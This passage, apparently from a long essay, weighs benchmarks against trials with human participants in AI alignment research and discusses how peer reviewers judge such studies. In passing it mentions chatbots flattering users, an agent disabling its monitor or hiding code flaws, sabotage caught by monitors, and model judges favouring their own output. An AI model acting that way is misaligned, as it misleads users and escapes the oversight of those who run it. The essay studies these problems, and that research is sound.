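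Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set out four ways in which the two fields can deal with their differences:

- **Radical confrontation:** each side tries to discredit the other.
- **Disengagement:** researchers avoid the disagreement, for instance by insisting on sticking to technical work.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence:** the two sides share conferences and divide the topics between them.
- **Critical bridging:** they state their disagreements openly and work together on problems they share.

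The boundary view can hold under compartmentalised coexistence, without any confrontation. An agreement that one group handles models and another handles people can leave nobody responsible for how a particular model affects its users. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of this danger for problems that fall between safety and ethics, but they did not measure how common each mode is, so their scheme describes only possibilities.

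Among the terms that best distinguished AI ethics papers from AI safety papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data, participatory methods, which involve affected people in research or design, belonged only to ethics. But the ethics papers came from two conferences, AIES and FAccT, while the safety papers came from an earlier collection and the output of 35 organisations and some individual researchers, because no peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety. A method could be missing from the safety set because those organisations don't use it or because safety researchers who do were not on the list.

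The survey by Bo and colleagues is the most direct evidence against the boundary view, because technical researchers rated a preference for leaving human studies to other disciplines as a much smaller barrier than lack of time. Defenders can reply that people don't notice a boundary they have always taken for granted. But if they would accept a high rating as support and explain away a low one, the survey can't support their view either.

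### Separation as a division of labour

Separate fields may be efficient, because running a good experiment on people and looking inside a neural network each take training. A researcher who tries to do both may do one badly, and the poor quality of many user studies in explainable AI suggests that this happens. Close-knit groups also save time. One independent researcher told Transformer that it is "so much easier" to work with people he already knows, because he doesn't have to vet them.

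The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave a formal argument for dividing scientific work in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He asked how a community should spread its members over rival methods for solving one problem. If everyone chose the most promising method, the community would have nothing to fall back on if that method failed. Suppose 100 researchers can use method A or method B, at most one of which will work, and extra people help less and less:

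chance that a method succeeds = maximum chance × researchers ÷ (researchers + 10)

Suppose method A has at most a 60 per cent chance of solving the problem, and method B at most 30 per cent. If all 100 people work on A, the probability of solving it is 55 per cent. If 60 work on A and 40 on B, the probability rises to 75 per cent, even though everyone agrees B is the worse method.

Kitcher's more surprising point was that ambition can produce nearly the right division of researchers. In a simple case, each person on the successful team is equally likely to win a single prize. With everyone on A, a researcher's chance of winning is about half of 1 per cent, and the first to switch to B would have a chance of almost 3 per cent. People keep switching until the two chances are equal, which happens with 70 on A and 30 on B. The community then has a 75 per cent chance of success, within half a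 percentage point of the best possible. Researchers who care only about credit can therefore serve the community well even if they don't admire each other's methods.

Kitcher's argument applies only partly to alignment. In his model, researchers compete for the same prize, so a neglected method attracts people because few others are using it. If a user study earns credit at CHI but hardly any among alignment researchers, its rarity in alignment won't attract anyone. The methods in his model are also substitutes, so one success is enough, whereas alignment researchers often need both technical and human-participant evidence for a single claim. Suppose a monitoring program flags 95 per cent of a model's attempts at sabotage, and human reviewers respond correctly to half of those flags, so that 47.5 per cent of the attempts are stopped. Two groups can measure the two rates separately, but someone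 has to read both papers and combine the rates to get the overall figure.

### Whether findings travel

Alignment researchers lose little by leaving user studies to CHI if results from one community reach the other and change what its members do. Otherwise, this division of labour does harm, even if nobody intended it.

Research on sycophancy has at least spread beyond the field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include sycophancy in their list of safety topics, and psychologists have since studied it in experiments on people, such as *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025), which Bo and colleagues cite. It is not yet clear whether results like this will change how developers train models or only get mentioned in the introductions of alignment papers.

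There are some signs that findings spread poorly between fields. Transformer reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability research "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. If techniques can fail to spread between two technical fields, findings about users may spread even less easily. This evidence is anecdotal, though, and researchers in most fields make similar complaints about newcomers.

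Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety and ethics papers had become more alike, mainly because safety papers had moved towards ethics papers. They compared the two fields year by year, using numerical representations of the meaning of titles and abstracts. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all academic prose more uniform. Even if the topics did converge, that would not show that researchers in one field use the other's findings.

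Tracing how alignment papers use particular findings would be more informative. Researchers could collect papers that rely on a person to oversee a model and check what each assumes about that person's accuracy. A paper uses another field's work if it takes its error rate from an experiment on human judges, but not if it cites the experiment and then assumes a perfect judge. If most papers used the experimental error rates, the case for an efficient division of labour would be strong. Papers that cited the experiments but assumed a perfect judge would be evidence of a harmful separation, though researchers would need to ask the authors, or examine how reviewers respond to submissions of such experiments, to find out whether the cause was a boundary or ignorance.

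Another response is to redraw the boundary. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers from human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning. They criticise much of the earlier research for treating alignment as a one-way process in which developers fit a system to fixed human goals. People's values and habits change as they use AI, so Shen and colleagues add a second process, "aligning humans to AI", which includes helping people understand and criticise AI as well as adapt to it. A year-long study of how a chatbot changes its users' opinions would count as alignment research under this definition, even if nobody used the results to train a model.

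Broadening the definition of alignment would be what Gieryn calls expansion, because it would bring a large body of existing work under a name that currently attracts attention and money. A funder or conference organiser who adopted the broader definition would have a reason to accept human studies, but reviewers would still need to know how to judge them. A serious case can also be made for keeping the definition narrow. Some engineers complain that recommendations from AI ethics are too broad to build into a model, and researchers who fear a catastrophe within a few years may worry that a field responsible for every effect of AI on people would neglect the problem they consider most urgent.

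## The view that benchmarks are often the better evidence

The shortage of human studies may largely reflect sensible decisions about where to spend effort. On this view, benchmarks give more precise answers than human trials to many alignment questions, and other researchers can check those answers and update them when the next model comes out. Its defenders hold that most alignment questions are about what a model does, and that a few good human studies may be enough for the rest.

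### Results that anyone can check

Mark Liberman, a language-processing researcher, uses the term "common task" for a research contest with shared data and a fixed scoring rule. DARPA's speech-recognition contests of the 1980s were early examples. Another is CASP, a contest to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. CASP has run about every two years since 1994, and DeepMind later won it with its AlphaFold system.

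In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) attributes the speed of machine learning to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun, and setting challenges with a public leaderboard. Together they produce what he calls frictionless reproducibility, which lets a researcher rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something and see whether the score improves. Donoho thinks progress slows if any of the three is missing. For example, some DARPA contestants kept their code secret, so nobody could build on it. His example of a field with no common dataset is clinical research on human subjects, where the data are often private and only a few approved researchers see them.

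An alignment benchmark can meet all three conditions. Anyone who doubts a published sycophancy score can download the prompts and run them again. To check a trial of flattery, they would have to recruit new participants, and a different result could come from a mistake in the first study or a difference between the two groups.

But methods that are easy to reuse can spread for that reason alone. Donoho watched biologists adopt Seurat, a program for analysing data from single cells, until a colleague told him that nobody would take their work seriously without it. He concluded that Seurat had spread, despite competing programs, because it was easy to use and made attractive plots, "almost divorced from other considerations". Researchers could adopt a weak benchmark in the same way. Trials can also become easier to check if teams publish their materials, analysis code and anonymised conversations.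 Others can then test everything except how the same people would have responded to a different model.

Moritz Hardt, who wrote *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, regards model rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks, because rankings have carried over from one dataset to another and scores have not. Under statistical theory, researchers should lock test data away, because repeated use lets them tailor models to it. Machine-learning researchers instead put it online, and more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Even so, popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. The ImageNet order also held on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible.

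Hardt's argument supports the claim that one model is more sycophantic than another. It gives much less support to the claim that a model is safe enough to release, because that depends on how often the model fails, not on its rank. Hardt also believes that rankings have become less reliable for language models, because a worse model may have trained on more material like the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) proposes giving every model the same extra training on a benchmark's task before testing it, which makes conflicting rankings agree. This is a fair way to compare what models could do, but users get the model as the company released it, so a safety test usually has to measure that version.

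### Models that change during a trial

Much of the case against trials comes from people who run them. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a revised version of Paskov and colleagues' interview study, describes nine methodological problems with trials. One interviewee said that reviewers may ask for results on another model, but a trial is "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run".

Four of the problems bear most directly on the comparison with benchmarks.

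| Problem | Effect on a trial | Solutions that interviewees proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Changing models | Participants may use different systems under the same name | Developers keep a version fixed for the whole study, label every version, or give researchers secure access to saved copies |
| Shifting baselines | Everyday software now includes AI, so it is hard to say what "without AI" means, and results from different years are hard to compare | Researchers state which tool or way of working the AI replaces, and agree on standard control conditions |
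| Uneven user skill | A novice may gain little from a model but a good deal after six months' practice | Researchers measure skill at recruitment, balance it between groups, offer training or adjust for it in the analysis |
| Leakage between groups | Control participants use AI anyway, or pick up strategies from people who have it | Researchers monitor AI use, lend out restricted laptops, keep the groups apart, and let people admit to breaches without penalty |

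These are practitioners' suggestions, and Paskov and colleagues did not test them. Some depend on the cooperation of AI companies, and only one interviewee worked at one. Others conflict with each other. For instance, paying participants for good results makes a task more realistic but also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Participants also know whether they are using a chatbot, so their expectations may affect how they perform. Researchers can only partly address this, by hiding that information from the people who grade the work.

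One interviewee suggested avoiding recruitment by using phased product launches. Companies often release a feature to some users before others. If the order depends on something unrelated to who the users are, such as server capacity, comparing early and late users approximates a randomised trial. This comparison costs little and involves the people whose behaviour researchers want to understand.

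Paskov and colleagues also rated how specific each of the nine problems is to language models. They considered only one, that models change, to be new. Problems with baselines, user skill, leakage and expectations had precedents in other trials, though the usual remedies were inadequate. For the other four, which included recruitment and documentation, standard methods mostly worked. Trials therefore need careful design, but these problems are not a reason to give up on trials.

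Benchmarks also go out of date. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of safety-benchmark developers, notes that many public benchmarks become invalid because test questions leak into training data or scores rise too high to distinguish between models. Adding harder questions as models improve may not solve this, since the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds. Still, a team can write new benchmark questions much faster than it can repeat an eight-week trial.

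The objection about speed is strongest when a trial measures how much a particular model helps or harms its users. A trial can instead study a behaviour that many models share. Only the trial can measure how the behaviour affects users, but a benchmark can then track how often each new model does it. For example, researchers could give two groups the same model, with instructions to flatter one group and be plain with the other. Suppose flattery made an extra 12 in every 100 users refuse to apologise after a quarrel. If a benchmark then showed that an old model flattered users in half of such conversations and its replacement in a quarter, the estimated harm would fall from 6 users in 100 to 3. This assumes that the new model's flattery is as persuasive as the old one's, which researchers could check with a small follow-up trial every year or two.

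### Failures that need no user

Some of the failures that alignment researchers fear most involve no user. An AI agent working alone might switch off the program that monitors it or hide a flaw in code it has written. Researchers can test for this by putting the agent in a simulated company network and reading the logs. Human participants would add cost and random variation without making the result more informative.

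Automated tests are also much better at finding rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000. An automated test with 30,000 conversations would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. A study in which 110 people each had 20 conversations would have about a 20 per cent chance.

These figures assume that the automated conversations include the situations that cause the failure, but safety benchmarks seldom search widely for them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81 per cent) test only for known risks with triggers chosen in advance. Just two look for failures that nobody had anticipated. More than two-thirds use single exchanges, although an agent's most worrying behaviour may appear only after hours of work. The argument is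 therefore stronger for automated tests that could be built than for most existing safety benchmarks.

Other feared failures concern systems that don't exist yet. Researchers can't recruit users for such a system or run a benchmark on it, so either method requires extrapolating from current models. Irving and Askell saw this problem as a reason to study people, and proposed having them stand in for AI debaters. The people who oversee a future system will probably have better tools than today's overseers but similar attention spans and biases, so researchers can study those limits now.

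### Small trials and large benchmarks

Human studies often have too few participants to answer their research question. In a trial of 110 people, the median size in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, a simple comparison of two equal groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation, which is fairly large for behavioural research. It would detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations less than one time in five. A benchmark can put the same thousand prompts to every model at little cost, without the risk of participants dropping out or talking to one another.

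Human-participant studies can be large, though. Three of the 16 studies had more than 1,000 participants, and the largest had nearly 5,000. Using more prompts also reduces only random error, so it doesn't correct for prompts that measure the wrong thing.

Many benchmark papers don't account for chance either. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Only 16.0 per cent of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53.4 per cent gave any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Contested definitions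 were common in alignment benchmarks because they measured concepts such as harmlessness. The exact percentages are uncertain, since reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. Still, anyone who discounts user studies for poor controls has reason to discount many benchmarks too.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the phenomenon they want to measure, isolate it from other skills, sample tasks that represent it, report uncertainty, examine the errors and explain why a score supports the intended claim. These practices, which experimental psychologists would recognise, do not always require a user study, but they do reduce the benchmark's advantage in speed.

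A safety benchmark's results can depend heavily on its scoring method. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the prompts from the scoring methods of five benchmarks that draw on AI companies' usage policies, then tried all 25 combinations on 13 open models. One benchmark's own scorer rated 97 per cent of the answers to its prompts unsafe, while another benchmark's scorer, which looks for specific harmful details, rated about 12 per cent of the same answers unsafe.

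Rankings were steadier than scores, as Hardt would expect, but mainly at the extremes. One model stayed among the three safest in every comparison, while a model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 places. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. What counts as a privacy violation depends heavily on who is asking and why, and a prompt may not make that clear.

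Desai, Truong and colleagues found a similar problem across 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked models quite differently. BBQ-accuracy, a social bias benchmark, correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. Neither team compared benchmarks with human outcomes. Benchmarks may disagree because they use different but reasonable definitions of a concept, or agree because they share the same mistake.

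### Simulated participants

Simulated participants offer something closer to a user study at a fraction of the cost. If a simulated conversation cost five cents, 400 of them would cost $20 and might finish within an hour. A half-hour online experiment on 400 people would cost $2,400. A team could repeat the simulated study on every new model. It could also test sustained manipulation or dangerous advice without putting anyone at risk.

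Paskov and colleagues report a more modest proposal to use AI agents in pilot studies. The agents might reveal confusing instructions or a loophole in the task before researchers pay any participants. Researchers could also test a design on many simulated profiles to decide which groups to recruit. Paskov and colleagues recommend this only as a complement to research with people, because agents may not behave as people do.

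The case for replacing people is strongest for raters, because researchers can check their judgments one at a time. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems, and used a language model to grade the replies. Its grades matched an expert's exactly on 77 per cent of 30 sampled items, though with so few items the true rate could plausibly be from 59 to 88 per cent. The grades differed mainly where the expert inferred a meaning that the words did not state. These disagreements suggest that a simulated rater is most reliable when a written rule and the explicit wording settle the answer.

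Hardt also notes that language models acting as judges tend to favour their own output. Researchers can correct for this with a small set of human labels, but when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction can at most halve the number of human labels a study needs, for example from 1,000 to 500. Simulated raters therefore save the least on the newest and most capable models, where alignment researchers often have the most to learn.

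Simulated users have a harder task than raters, because they must change their beliefs and behaviour as real users would. Prompting one model to play a thousand people gives a precise estimate of how that model responds, but may reveal little about how people differ. The simulation could also fail in the cases that matter. A model trained on thousands of articles about manipulation may detect a trick that would fool most people, or be swayed by an argument that most people would ignore. Researchers can have some confidence in simulated users if someone has compared them with real ones on a similar task and in a similar population. If no one has, Bo and colleagues have reason to complain that simulations save time and money but weaken construct validity.

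### Which claims need people

Whether researchers can do without participants depends on the claim they want to make.

| Claim | Does it need new data from people? | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sometimes disables its monitor | No | Automated tests and logs |
| One model gives in to users more often than another | Only to check the scoring | A benchmark with a validated scorer |
| A reply violates someone's privacy | Yes, until people have settled what counts | Ratings from people, then an automated scorer |
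| Users often receive a certain kind of harmful reply | Usually not | Benchmark results combined with records of real use |
| Flattery makes users less willing to apologise | Yes | A randomised trial |
| A human overseer would catch sabotage | Yes | Tests of overseers as well as of the monitoring program |

Claims about how often users receive harmful replies are easy to confuse with claims about how much harm they suffer. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating the first by adjusting a benchmark result for real use:

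calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real conversations on the topic

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of a benchmark's self-harm prompts and 95.1 per cent of its prompts on hate and toxicity. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, hate and toxicity came up nearly three times as often as self-harm. Combining these figures gives an estimate of how often the model would fail to refuse such prompts in real use: about 1 in every 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in every 100,000 for hate and toxicity, a much larger difference than the refusal rates suggest. The calculation requires records of how people use chatbots, but no new participants.

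Yu and colleagues' teenage mental-health benchmark shows a limit of this method. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell below a good standard in 12.5 per cent of cases. Yet the estimated "potential-harm burden" was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because the team assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate could help a regulator decide which product to examine first, but it does not measure how many teenagers came to harm, and the team doesn't claim that it does.

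A low share of human studies could therefore be reasonable. One good trial of how flattery affects users might support a hundred benchmark papers, provided that their authors used its results and someone repeated the trial as models and users changed. Without such a trial, a hundred papers that inferred harm to users from benchmark scores would have a gap in their evidence, however good the benchmarks were.

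Even where benchmarks are the better evidence, researchers may have chosen them for other reasons. The researchers Bo and colleagues surveyed rated lack of time and money as bigger barriers than doubts about human studies, so a belief that benchmarks are better does not seem to be the main reason these researchers run so few human studies.

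## How reviewers judge studies with participants

The credit argument holds even if reviewers treat benchmarks and user studies alike. If they are harder on user studies, researchers have a stronger reason to avoid them. Researchers surveyed by Bo and colleagues rated concern about acceptance as one of the smallest barriers, but an author sees the reviews of only a few papers and could easily miss a moderate disadvantage.

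### Judging work by another field's standards

*How Professors Think* (2009), by the sociologist Michèle Lamont, examines how academics from different disciplines agree on which work is good, based on twelve American panels that awarded funding in the social sciences and humanities. Scholars in these fields disagree about what counts as evidence, and some doubt that social research can prove a theory at all. Yet almost every panellist in the 81 interviews analysed in *Fairness as Appropriateness* (Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow, 2009) thought that the panel had been fair and had identified the best proposals.

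Mallard and colleagues attribute this to cognitive contextualisation, panellists' habit of judging each proposal by the standards of its own field. Reviewers who judged a trial of flattery this way would ask whether the team had randomly assigned participants and measured something that matters, and wouldn't mark it down for lacking a new algorithm.

Machine-learning reviewers may find it hard to judge studies with participants. *How Quality Is Recognized by Peer Review Panels* (Lamont and Guetzkow, 2016) describes a comparison between Lamont's panels and panels at the Academy of Finland. It found that science panels, whose members may share a single idea of quality, put less emphasis on respecting different methods. Lamont's panellists also met in person and usually deferred to whoever knew the field. Conference reviewers write their first reports alone, and none of them may have run a trial.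 If one reviewer in ten could assess a trial and conferences assigned reviewers at random, a group of three would have only a 27 per cent chance of including at least one who could. Letting reviewers bid for papers should raise that chance, because people tend to bid for papers they understand.

Fields also look for originality in different places. Among the remarks about originality that Lamont and Guetzkow classified, 27 per cent of those from social scientists concerned the method, compared with 4 per cent of those from humanities scholars. A flattery trial might use a standard design and an old questionnaire, so that only its finding is new. ICLR reviewers score a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and also give an overall rating. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that the overall rating correlates most strongly with contribution,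 followed by soundness. A reviewer who considers effects on users to be another field's question (a form of boundary-work) could therefore find the trial sound and still recommend rejection.

### Expertise and novelty

Conferences could look for more reviewers who know how to run human studies, but those reviewers might give lower scores. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at an American medical school as an experiment. They recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each 15 of the 150 proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was judging them.

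Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. On a ten-point scale, the most distant evaluators scored a proposal about 1.1 points higher than the closest ones, or 0.86 points higher after adjusting for how generous each evaluator was in general. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more of a proposal's faults. A psychologist might similarly spot a leading question in a flattery trial that a machine-learning researcher would miss. The psychologist's lower score would then be a better judgment of the study, but it would still make the study less likely to be published.

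Boudreau and colleagues also found a penalty for novelty, though the evidence is weaker. They measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Among 689 pairs of evaluator and proposal, the most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points below the least novel. The most novel fifth accounted for most of the penalty, and a little novelty raised scores. The team could not randomise novelty, so this estimate depends on adjustments for the proposal authors' publication records, the proposals' topics and other features. Without these adjustments, the difference was only 0.25 points and could easily have been due to chance.

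By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human evaluators were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel. User studies may not be novel in this sense anyway, because a randomised trial is an old method, even if it is unusual at a machine-learning conference. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect reviewers to penalise user studies for novelty. Its result on expertise suggests that machine-learning reviewers might be more lenient towards them than specialists would be.

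### Shortcuts and requests for more

Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, argue that reviewers have an almost impossible task because they must rank papers with different strengths on a single scale. To cope, reviewers use shortcuts and may reject a paper because its method doesn't beat the best existing score, its topic is narrow or its approach is outside the mainstream. Rogers and Augenstein drew mainly on their own experience in natural language processing and did not discuss user studies.

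Reviewers, they suggest, replace the hard question of how good a paper is with an easier one, such as whether there is an obvious way to improve it. For almost every paper, there is. Reviewers can ask for one more model in a benchmark paper, and for more participants, another country or a longer follow-up in a user study.

Unjustified requests seem to be common. Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LazyReview*, had experts classify 500 passages from 2022 peer reviews of language-processing papers. The most frequent shortcut was a demand for extra experiments without a good reason. However, a language model had first picked out passages that looked like shortcuts, so the sample indicates which shortcuts are most common but not how often reviewers use them. Even with improved guidelines, the experts agreed only moderately on the classifications.

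The best-documented complaints about reviewers' demands on user studies come from human-computer interaction, where such studies are normal. Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo (2026) recount the long dispute in *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI*. In 2007 and 2008, critics warned that reviewers expected a usability study from every paper, whether or not it suited the research. In 2009, the computer scientist James Landay complained of demands for large numbers of participants and two to four years of extra work. Qualitative researchers have since objected that reviewers ask for larger samples regardless of a study's purpose. Asking for more participants makes sense if a paper estimates how many users a chatbot misleads, but not if it uses a dozen long interviews to learn how people decide to trust one.

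Felix Navarro and colleagues also interviewed 18 authors of papers on systems that use language models. The interviewees said that reviewers increasingly expected a technical evaluation as well as a user study, and some of the tension seemed to come from a clash with machine-learning norms. A team that sends its chatbot trial to CHI to avoid unsympathetic reviewers may therefore have to add a benchmark. The sample was small, though, and people with bad experiences may have been more eager to take part.

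Similar accounts from machine-learning conferences are hard to find. Reviewers there may rarely call a user study too small or out of scope, or authors may not publicise such reviews. ICLR makes its reviews public, so researchers could search them for these objections. They would also need to count equivalent objections to benchmark papers to tell whether reviewers criticise user studies more often.

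### Why authors can't tell from experience

Luck plays a large part in conference decisions. NeurIPS measured this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the results.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
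| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The two committees did better than chance, but each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A researcher whose user study is rejected therefore can't tell whether the reviewers disliked the method or the paper was unlucky. Even 20 decisions would be too few for the researcher to detect a disadvantage of five percentage points in acceptance rate.

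Committees also disagreed about which papers needed ethics review, which matters for studies that may harm participants. In 2021, one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other set flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Whether a conference gives a study of manipulation extra scrutiny may therefore depend heavily on who reviews it.

More recent estimates differ on whether luck has become more important. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) modelled ICLR's final scores and decisions from 2017 to 2025 and estimated that two committees would disagree on 20 to 25 per cent of papers, with no clear trend. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) found that first-round scores became worse at separating papers between 2023 and 2027. In its simulations, where these scores alone decide acceptance, the chance of rejecting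 a paper in the top tenth rose from 13 to 25 per cent. The results can both be right, because reviewers often change their scores after the first round.

Luck affects benchmarks too, so it is not a bias against human studies, though it matters more to researchers who submit fewer papers.

### The missing direct test

No published study seems to have tested whether machine-learning reviewers give lower scores to work with participants. The closest, *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), compared topics using 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. Papers with the same average score had different chances of acceptance in different topics. Among 2026 papers that scored about 5, the median gap in the chance of acceptance between two topics was 6.2 percentage points.

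Across all six years, the average acceptance rate at that score was 52.6 per cent for the five most successful topics and 6.6 per cent for the five least successful. These are the extremes of 55 topics, some with little more than 50 papers, so chance must account for part of the difference. But topic still helped to predict acceptance after Xu and colleagues controlled for score and year. Area chairs seem to use information besides the scores, though they may be legitimately correcting for reviewers who are stricter in some fields than in others.

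Xu and colleagues did not sort papers by whether people took part. One hint about how such studies fare is that work on society and fairness was among the three categories with the largest disadvantages. However, ICLR used that label only in 2024, Xu and colleagues warn that unclear definitions may partly explain the result, and many papers on fairness involve no participants. Fast-growing topics tended to have higher acceptance rates, so a user study of a fashionable problem such as sycophancy could benefit from its topic even if reviewers disliked its method.

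A better study of existing records would match papers with and without participants on topic, year and type of claim, then compare their scores and decisions. ICLR had about 18,790 submissions in 2026. McKee's figures imply that 6 per cent of NeurIPS papers collected data from people. If the same share applied to ICLR, there would be about 1,100 such papers. Matching each with four papers without participants would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about four percentage points in acceptance rates. Most of the 1,100 would contain only ratings or annotations, so the estimate for user studies alone would be less precise.

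Matching can't fully solve the problem of who submits. If the best human studies go to *Science* or CHI, those at ICLR could receive low scores because they are weaker. If authors expect a hostile reception and submit only their strongest human studies, average scores could look normal despite a real bias. An experiment would avoid both problems:

1. Researchers choose a set of claims about users, such as that flattery makes people less willing to apologise, and a set of claims about models, such as that one model flatters more than another.
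2. For each claim they write two short papers of similar length and quality, one that reports a trial with participants and one that reports a benchmark.
3. They recruit reviewers from one conference's pool and randomly assign each of them several papers, but never both versions of the same claim.
4. Reviewers fill in the usual form and list any further evidence they would want before accepting the paper.
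5. The researchers compare the scores that each reviewer gave to trials and benchmarks, which removes differences in how harsh reviewers are.

Good reviewers should prefer a trial with participants for a claim about users and a benchmark for a claim about models, so a comparison of how they score the two methods has to include both kinds of claim. If reviewers scored the two equally for a claim about users, that would suggest they undervalue the trial.

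Conference organisers have shown that they can randomise reviewing on a large scale. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026 in which organisers randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited use. Acceptance rates were almost identical, at 26.5 and 27.0 per cent. The experiment did not concern user studies, but a conference could similarly, for example, add a reviewer with experience of human studies to a random half of the papers that contain them.

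### What a short rebuttal encourages

Reviewers can also influence human studies by asking for them. A machine-learning reviewer who doubts an automated score may ask the authors to add a human evaluation. The authors then have a few days to respond and a lot to gain from persuading the reviewer.

Arbuzov and colleagues found that in 2025, ICLR reviewers raised 30 per cent of ratings after the first round and lowered 1.5 per cent. They also found that, among papers with one rating well below the others, ICLR accepted 53 per cent when that reviewer raised the rating and 19 per cent when the reviewer did not. Some of the difference must reflect the papers themselves, since a good paper is easier to defend. Still, authors whose only critic wants a human evaluation have good reason to produce one quickly.

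In that time, they might ask 20 people to choose between two answers, but they could hardly follow people through a real quarrel. The reviewer's request therefore produces mostly human-participant evidence that uses people to measure a model's output.

Even that evidence may be too weak to be useful. Suppose 50 per cent of people who use a plain chatbot refuse to apologise after a quarrel, compared with 60 per cent of those who use a flattering one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, the trial would need

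participants per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

In this formula, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance and 0.84 to 80 per cent power. The bracket in the middle measures how much individual outcomes vary. Detecting half the difference, five percentage points, would require roughly four times as many people.

A preference test needs fewer people because each rater sees both answers, and the researcher only has to show that the share who prefer one of them differs from 50 per cent.

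| Study | Number of people | Chance of detecting 60% against 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Quick preference test, one judgment each | 20 | 13% |
| Larger preference test, one judgment each | 194 | 80% |
| Trial with two equal groups | 110 | 18% |
| Trial with two equal groups | 770 | 80% |

The 110-person trial is the same size as the median uplift study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers. With 20 raters, a result is significant only if at least 15 choose the same answer. If the true preference for one answer is 60 per cent, the test will usually miss it, and any significant result in its favour will overstate it as 75 per cent or more.

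Researchers often collect more judgments by giving each rater many items. If three raters each judge 100 pairs, they provide 300 judgments, but these aren't independent. A rater who likes long answers, for example, will apply that preference across all 100 pairs. With a correlation of only 0.05 between judgments from the same rater, the 300 judgments contain about as much information as 50 independent ones. Three people also can't show how much a wider population varies, however many pairs they judge.

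### Old problems in human evaluation

Researchers in natural language processing documented these weaknesses before most current alignment research was done. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) concluded in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that the most common type of human rating study was too small to detect the modest differences between models that researchers often wanted to measure.

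There was also little agreement on what to measure. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined 165 papers on text generation and found more than 200 terms for the qualities people rated. If one team asks raters about "fluency" and another about "naturalness", readers can't tell whether the results are comparable unless both teams define their terms.

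In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) looked for human evaluations that other laboratories could rerun. Only 13 per cent of the papers they considered were practical to reproduce and had enough information to do so. They then found flaws in all but one of the experiments they selected to repeat.

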